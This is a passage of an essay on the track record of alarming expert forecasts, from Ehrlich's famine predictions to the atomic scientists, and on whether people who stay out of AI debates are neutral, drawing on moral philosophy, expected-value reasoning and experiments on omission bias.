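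Famine hasn't disappeared, and the World Peace Foundation finds that deaths from it have recently been rising again. Governments and wars have caused many of the worst famines, including the one that killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961. People can starve in one country while food is plentiful worldwide, which is different from the general shortage that Ehrlich predicted.

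### The bet with Julian Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, bet Ehrlich on the prices of five metals. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, in amounts worth $1,000 altogether. Simon would pay the difference if their combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was lower. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

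Reason says the price had fallen by more than 50%, but Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, give 36%. The cheque agrees with the lower figure. US consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the metals would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep their real value. The fall was therefore

576 / 1,580 ≈ 36%

Simon was partly lucky with the dates. Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, reports the argument that an oil shock had pushed mineral prices to a peak in 1980. Our World in Data finds that if the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have cost more than at the start. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examines prices from 1900 to 2007 and concludes that Ehrlich would have won most bets of this kind.

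The bet is weak evidence about famine because it was about the price of metals, not food, and prices over ten years depend heavily on the state of the economy. It was still useful because Ehrlich had to say in advance what would count against him.

### When alarm justified force

Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich also wanted the United States to send India helicopters and surgical instruments, and to press it to sterilise men who had fathered a certain number of children. India sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes required the operation for a ration card. China later restricted most families to one child.

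Demsas shows that these policies resembled what Ehrlich had called for, but not that his book caused them. India had run family planning programmes since the 1950s, and the government that forced people into sterilisation had suspended many civil liberties. Still, a widespread belief that catastrophe was close made compulsion easier to defend. Birth rates also fell sharply in many countries that didn't use force.

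A passive government would have been better for the people whom India sterilised against their will. But concern about population also led to crop research and voluntary contraception, which were worth paying for even if no famine was coming, and people could refuse the contraception. Forced sterilisation could be justified, if at all, only if Ehrlich's forecast was right, and it was often irreversible.

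### Whether the warnings prevented the disasters

Defenders of a failed warning often say it failed because people listened, and this does happen. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the amounts in the atmosphere later fell. It is possible to trace how this warning led to a decision that had a measurable result.

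The defence works poorly for Ehrlich, who had said that famine would come whatever anyone did and so can't easily claim that action prevented it. Plant breeders had begun work on the new crops long before his book appeared in 1968, and population growth was about to slow. Older worries about hunger did help to bring in money for the breeders' research, and later alarm about population helped to bring in funding for family planning. Such warnings may therefore have done some good, but his book came too late to explain why the 1970s passed without the famines he expected.

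The American atomic bomb project didn't stop a German bomb, because Germany gave up for its own reasons. The arms race that scientists warned of in 1945 happened despite their efforts to prevent it. The claim that their efforts helped is most plausible for nuclear war, since the scientists spread the idea that such a war would be a disaster for all sides and helped design agreements against it. But nobody can show how likely war would have been without their work.

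A warning can also help cause what its author fears. Szilard dreaded a world with atomic bombs, but his warning about Germany helped bring about the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942. He told a colleague that it would go down as a "black day" in human history.

### An "AI Hiroshima"

People who work on AI risk have been interested in Szilard for years. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace that examined whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully acted to reduce its risk. He certainly foresaw it, but it is much less clear that he reduced the risk.

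The historian Garton Ash uses the phrase "AI Hiroshima" for a disaster that might shock the world into controlling AI. He is sure the chance of some AI disaster is over 90%, but he doubts a single one would be enough. A few states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons, whereas AI looks to him like ten Manhattan Projects run by competing companies. Fear of mutual destruction restrained the nuclear powers, but he sees no obvious equivalent between the United States and China. An AI disaster would also harm some countries and companies more than others.

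If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy both countries, so they have a common interest in preventing it. But neither has seen it happen, and people still disagree about whether superintelligence would be deadly, whereas everyone could see what a bomb had done to Hiroshima. If governments again took 25 years to agree on a treaty, it would also come far too late for most of the dates that AI forecasters now give.

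ETV Bharat quotes Alexandr Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, as saying that many physicists would consider the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann Hypothesis. Even if this is true, the comparison is only about how hard each is to work out. The bomb changed history because it could destroy a city, and building it took enormous factories as well as clever physicists.

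AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways too. A nuclear weapon can't design a better one or act on goals of its own. Ordinary people also have no use for one, whereas millions want to use AI, so restricting AI means giving up benefits as well as avoiding dangers.

Belfield's lesson about races is more useful, although he drew it in 2022, before the current rivalry between AI companies. He feared that researchers who worry about AI might support a rushed national project because they wrongly believed that an enemy had one. He suggested watching whether a rival's top researchers stop publishing, where its computing power goes and how much its government spends. AI companies now compete openly, so there is clearly a race, but it is still important to find out how hard each rival is trying, since even *AI 2027* seems to have overestimated China's effort.

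### How often such warnings are right

Belfield's critics noticed that both of his main examples involved experts who overestimated an enemy. He replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and couldn't say whether overestimating or underestimating was more common. Experts have also underestimated enemies. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four.

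Ehrlich and the atomic scientists are an equally poor sample. People remember the physicists because the bomb worked and Ehrlich because he was so badly wrong, but they have forgotten many other warnings, both true and false. Even two cases picked at random would be weak evidence of how often such warnings are right. If one turned out right and the other wrong, and we had started by treating every success rate as equally likely, the true rate could still easily be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

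A better estimate would require a list of expert warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, and rules for judging them. Those rules would be hard to write. For example, Szilard was right that a bomb was possible and that an arms race would follow, but wrong about how close Germany was to building one, so whether he was judged right would depend on which claim counted as the warning.

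## Whether a person who stays out of it is neutral

Most of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Someone with the same attitude to AI may call herself neutral, which can mean several things. A person is causally neutral if the outcome would be the same whatever she did, morally neutral if nobody can fairly blame her for it, and politically neutral if she takes no side on what to do. A person can be neutral in one sense but not another. For example, someone who writes an angry letter that nobody reads has taken a side without affecting the outcome.

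The question of neutrality arises for a person who never thinks about AI, for another who refuses to use it on principle, and for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

### The researcher who resigned

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

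Unlike the executives who issued warnings that year, Coxon gave up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that the race would force it to. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right about the danger.

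Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at Anthropic. They agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone who sees it should keep working for a company that builds the technology.

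Coxon's absence probably slowed Anthropic very little, because the company could hire a replacement. If the replacement did 95% as much, Anthropic lost 5% of one researcher's work. His announcement may have mattered more. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so it is hard to tell how much Coxon contributed. Amodei called for a slower pace the same month and gave other reasons.

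Coxon is not politically neutral and doesn't claim to be. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and said slowing the race might require agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances.

### The person who refuses to use AI

*You Don't Have to Use AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that people may decline to use AI without explaining themselves. Its model is Bartleby, a clerk in a Herman Melville story who answers his employer's instructions with "I would prefer not to". The essay also argues that the more disruptive a technology seems, the slower people should be to adopt it. It adds that if AI really is inevitable, it will arrive without their help, so they have no duty to hurry it along.

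This argument defends the freedom to refuse, whether or not refusal protects anyone else. In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, the scientists Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue that refusal won't protect society. They compare it with abstinence-only sex education, which research has found fails to reduce teenage pregnancy or even increases it. Billions of people will use AI anyway, they say, and people who know nothing about it will be easy to manipulate. They want communities to learn how AI works so that they can demand control over it.

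Their comparison shows that telling everyone to abstain is a poor policy, but not that one person who abstains does anything wrong. Abstinence-only teaching fails, yet a teenager who chooses to wait isn't making a mistake. People can also understand a technology without using it. As the New Atlantis essay remarks, nobody has to drive a car to see the exhaust. But Moore and Ogbunu are right that someone who only refuses to use AI isn't asking a company or a government to do anything.

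One person's refusal has a tiny direct effect. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, so losing one subscriber would cost the company about one 170-millionth of its revenue. If, like Bartleby, she gives no reason, the company can't distinguish her protest from a lack of interest. An institution can achieve more by refusing. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, said in 2025 that the publisher would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he and Anne DePies were in charge. His decision affects the artists DC hires, and he announced it publicly.

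A person who never thinks about AI may be less of a bystander than one who refuses to use it. She probably uses it without noticing, for instance in a search engine, and her pension fund may own shares in the companies that build it.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If they are right, a person who lets AI development take its course is less to blame for any harm it causes than the people who carry it out.

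Philippa Foot defended this distinction in "Killing and Letting Die" (1984). A driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may leave behind one person who is in danger elsewhere, but he may not reach the five by running over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the driver who runs someone over starts the sequence of events that kills, while the driver who passes by lets an existing danger run its course. Foot thought that people's right not to be harmed by others is generally stronger than their right to others' help.

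Jonathan Bennett doubted that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters morally. In one example, a man pushes a vehicle down a slope towards a victim, while another man sees a vehicle already rolling and doesn't put a rock in its way. On Bennett's analysis, most of the ways the first man could have moved would have spared the victim, but most of the ways the second could have moved would not. Bennett saw no reason why this difference should make one man's conduct worse.

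Bennett's analysis has odd results. Suppose a man is in a room where metallic dust will settle and complete an electric circuit, setting off an explosion, unless he moves about. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so under Bennett's test the man makes it happen by sitting still.

Fiona Woollard argues in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) that the distinction protects what belongs to a person. A woman's body and possessions are truly hers only if other people may not damage them for their own ends, so there is a rule against doing harm. They would also hardly be hers if she had to hand them over whenever somebody else needed them more, so she is permitted to allow some harm. Woollard still thinks that people must help others when doing so takes only a small sacrifice.

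This makes Coxon's resignation look less like generosity. If his work was adding to a risk that everyone would die, he owed it to other people to stop, much as a driver owes it to pedestrians to brake. Whether he also had to help them in other ways is a separate question.

Hubinger needs a different justification. His research may make AI safer, but he also lends his skill and reputation to a company that is building it. If his presence lowers the risk to everyone, even the people the company endangers have reason to want him there, but they have much less reason if he mainly makes the company look responsible.

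### The drowning child and the limits of a duty to help

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argues that allowing harm is wrong far more often than people suppose. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. Singer concludes that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so. He thinks it makes no difference whether the child is nearby or whether other people could help too.

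The passer-by can see the child, knows what to do and will almost certainly succeed. People who want to help with AI have none of these advantages. They may have to choose between campaigning for a halt and supporting a company they trust, and either choice has only a small chance of affecting the outcome. Singer's principle can still apply to them, but they have to weigh small chances of helping instead of a near-certain rescue.

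Someone who never thinks about AI is like someone on a beach who doesn't notice a drowning child. Whether they are to blame depends on whether they should have been looking. A lifeguard who misses the child because he is reading a novel is at fault, but a passing walker usually isn't. Legislators who ignore AI resemble the lifeguard, while private citizens are more like the walker, though ignorance becomes a weaker excuse once warnings have reached 100 million people.

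Following Singer's principle can also take up a person's whole life, because there is always another child to save. Samuel Scheffler thinks people are allowed to give extra weight to their own projects. Liam Murphy argues that they have to do only their fair share, even if others don't do theirs. With AI, a fair share might be small. If 100 million adults each spent five hours a year on the subject, the total would be 500 million hours, equal to the work of 250,000 people full time.

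The Catholic Church has its own account of shared responsibility. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers that founded modern Catholic social teaching. By choosing that date, Leo presented AI as a social question like industrial labour.

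In 1987, John Paul II defined solidarity as a commitment to the common good "because we are all really responsible for all". At Mass, Catholics confess what they have failed to do as well as what they have done. By this standard, a person who never thinks about AI can't excuse herself just by saying she did nothing. But John Paul II also said that people with more influence should feel responsible for the weaker, so shared responsibility needn't be equal. The head of an AI company would have far more to answer for than a nurse who never reads about AI.

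### Whether one person makes a difference

The simplest defence of staying out is that one person can't change anything. A common reply is that even a very small chance of affecting a very large outcome can be worth taking, because an action's expected value is the probability that it changes the outcome multiplied by the value of that change.

Suppose a law would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8 million expected lives. Someone spends ten hours campaigning for it and has one chance in 60 million of tipping the decision. This is about the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election with one vote, according to an estimate by Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin. Her ten hours are then worth

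8,000,000 / 60,000,000 ≈ 0.13 lives

If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, she would do about as much good by donating $670.

She might also be wrong about the law. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to a fifth (0.6 − 0.4) of what it was.

| Chance of tipping the decision | Expected lives saved if the law certainly helps | If it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm |
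|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 60 million | 0.13 | 0.027 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.008 | 0.0016 |

The effect of the law is invented, and the result depends on it as much as on the other assumptions. The example shows only that "one person makes no difference" can nearly always be true and still be a bad reason for doing nothing.

Shelly Kagan used similar reasoning about people who buy meat. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers a new batch. Since nobody knows which customer that is, each has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one expected death.

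Mark Budolfson objects that one person's expected effect may be far smaller than the average effect. In his example, a man prints 20,000 T-shirts a month although he always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. One more customer has practically no chance of changing how many he prints. The same can happen in politics. If a senator would change her vote after 10,000 letters but expects 3,000, give or take 500, one more letter will almost certainly not change her vote, and its writer's chance of changing it is far below 1/10,000.

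This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies refusing AI by the effect that refusing has on companies, because $240 is too small to notice among the normal changes in OpenAI's sales. It is less serious for people who try to influence a new political issue, where nobody knows how close a decision is. The estimate for voters avoids the problem entirely, because Gelman and his colleagues used election forecasts to calculate how likely a tie was.

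Julia Nefsky raises a different objection. Kagan's calculation depends on there being a point at which one more act makes a difference, and in some cases there may be no such point. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom increases the victims' pain by an amount too small to notice. Similarly, if AI-written falsehoods slowly erode people's trust in what they read, no single falsehood may make a noticeable difference.

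Nefsky suggests that people can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might not happen because too few people act that way. On this view, a citizen can have a reason to support a campaign even if it would end the same way without her. But this doesn't explain why she should choose the campaign over other good work in which she would make a difference.

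### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Calculations of this kind can also justify too much. On one of MacAskill's estimates, a trillion trillion people may live in the future. An action with one chance in a billion billion of saving them all would be worth

10^24 × 10^-18 = 1,000,000 lives

A tiny chance of a very large benefit would apparently be better than saving a thousand people from a fire for certain, yet nobody could tell whether the true chance was a thousand times smaller. Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

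One solution is to ignore any probability below some limit, but this causes trouble of its own. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of life. She can swap it for a ticket that offers ten times as long, with 99.9% of the previous chance of paying out, and can repeat the swap as often as she likes. Each swap looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them her chance of living any longer is

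0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 × 10^-22

To avoid this, she has to refuse at some point to accept a minute reduction in her chances for ten times as much life.

Ignoring chances below some limit can also be a mistake when many people face the same choice. If every voter ignored a one in 60 million chance of deciding an election, nobody would vote, even though voters together choose the government.

The example of the law is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts only people alive now and involves a chance that millions of voters already take seriously. The objection is much stronger against someone who admits that her action will almost certainly fail but justifies it by appealing to trillions of future people.

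### What the experiments on omission bias found

Psychologists have another explanation for why people stay out of things, which is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children through side effects. The students chose the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. A vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000 would still save one life on balance, but only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, and 23% would accept no deaths at all.

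When Ritov and Baron then told the students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the highest rate. In another experiment, 28 students decided whether to vaccinate an imaginary child of their own. On average, they would vaccinate only if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000. They accepted about 7 in 10,000 if the deaths came from the vaccine failing to work, not from side effects.

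The limit fell to about 4.4 when Ritov and Baron said that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but that no test could identify them, even though the overall risk was unchanged. People who know they lack some information may therefore put off acting even when they can't get it. That could be a common reaction to AI. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron also found that people preferred inaction even when it led to change. Omission bias could therefore make people reluctant to interfere with AI development, however much it might change their lives.

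*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated a related 1991 experiment that avoided the complications of vaccines. In one of its stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Each of the 313 participants read only one version of each story, so they couldn't adjust their answers by comparing versions.

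Participants judged harmful actions more immoral than harmful omissions by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and judged people more responsible for them by 0.40 to 0.53. At a difference of 0.45, if one participant who read about an action and one who read about an omission were picked at random, the first would give the harsher moral judgment about 62% of the time. Participants also expected slightly more regret after inaction, although earlier studies had found more regret after action.

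In a preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results from 21 samples. They found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations favoring inaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so this is better evidence that people judge inaction leniently than that they choose it too often.

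Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't prove that preferring inaction is always a mistake. Ritov and Baron accept that it is usually reasonable to distinguish between causing harm by acting and by failing to act, because people who cause harm by acting tend to know more and have worse intentions. They call the distinction an error when someone knows the consequences of both options. If the choice is between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population, they think one should kill the five, because that lowers everyone's risk of dying.

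But that is a moral argument, and no experiment can establish it. It is most convincing for a parent, whose child faces both risks. When a government makes a vaccine compulsory, some children die who would otherwise have lived, and the students responded to this difference. Foot or Woollard could regard their answers as a moral judgment rather than a bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, also challenge the usual interpretation of the vaccine studies. According to Jamison and colleagues' summary of the criticisms, some people may refuse to consider any option that carries a risk of death, and questions about balancing probabilities may be harder to answer than a choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating.

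The participants also knew the exact risks, which nobody does with AI. Ritov and Baron mention evidence that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias, so a minister or chief executive may be too eager to act.

### Good reasons for restraint

Someone may stay out because she can't tell which action would help. I. J. Good changed his mind about whether humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine, and people who favour caution would often undo what people who favour competition are trying to achieve. In the example of the law, someone who gave it only a 50% chance of helping would have no reason to campaign for it, and someone who gave it less would have a reason to oppose it. But this reason for staying out covers only the actions she is unsure about. She can be unsure about a worldwide halt and still be fairly confident that outsiders should inspect AI companies.

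There is another reason for restraint when any one person can act on behalf of everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers know a method that would make AI much more capable, and any of them can publish it. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each researcher has an independent 10% chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is

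1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If they agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would fall to about one in 7,000. A researcher who sees that nine equally well-informed colleagues have kept quiet should therefore suspect that she is wrong.

The curse also applies to companies, since one company that underestimates the danger can expose everyone to it. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon called it arrogant to accept the race and gamble on winning it from inside a private company. The curse applies much less to his resignation than it would to a leak of dangerous research, because he didn't commit anyone else to his decision.

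The 65% figure depends on the researchers making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty evidence, the chance could be as low as 10%. The curse can also cause harmful inaction. If any one of ten governments can block a useful treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the treaty again has a 65% chance of failing.

Finally, people have other things to do that may matter as much. If the campaigner in the example is 60% sure that the law helps, her ten hours do only about as much good as a $130 donation. A doctor could probably do more good by working ten extra hours and donating her pay. Someone caring for a sick parent has a duty to that parent, which she can't treat as just another way to produce benefits. People who are preparing to do more later, by investing or by following Karnofsky's advice to stay vigilant, may also look inactive.

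### When staying out is a mistake

Staying out is hardest to defend for people whose jobs give them influence over AI. A legislator who never learns about the subject is neglecting her work, even if learning about it would not have changed her votes. For private citizens, staying out is a mistake when they could easily do something useful but deliberately avoid finding out about it. A voter, for example, can support independent audits of AI companies without first deciding whether superintelligence is near, since both the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor want them.

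Private citizens who have given the subject some thought may reasonably stay out of it if they can't find an action that seems likely to help or if other people need them more. They needn't accept blame for every harm that AI later does, but they can't claim to have had no effect on politics. Where companies are free to build AI unless a government stops them, citizens who say nothing make it easier for companies to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that a disaster, and Bostrom might sometimes welcome it, but citizens who stay out haven't chosen either view.

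Staying out becomes a form of action when other people depend on a person's participation, or when that person refuses publicly in order to influence others. A publisher that turns down AI-generated art qualifies, but a customer who silently cancels a subscription hardly does. Yeniçağ reports that Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because AI is coming anyway. A company can easily replace one researcher, but it would have to slow down if half of them refused to continue. A joint refusal like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested would also be less vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because it could succeed only if many people reached the same conclusion.
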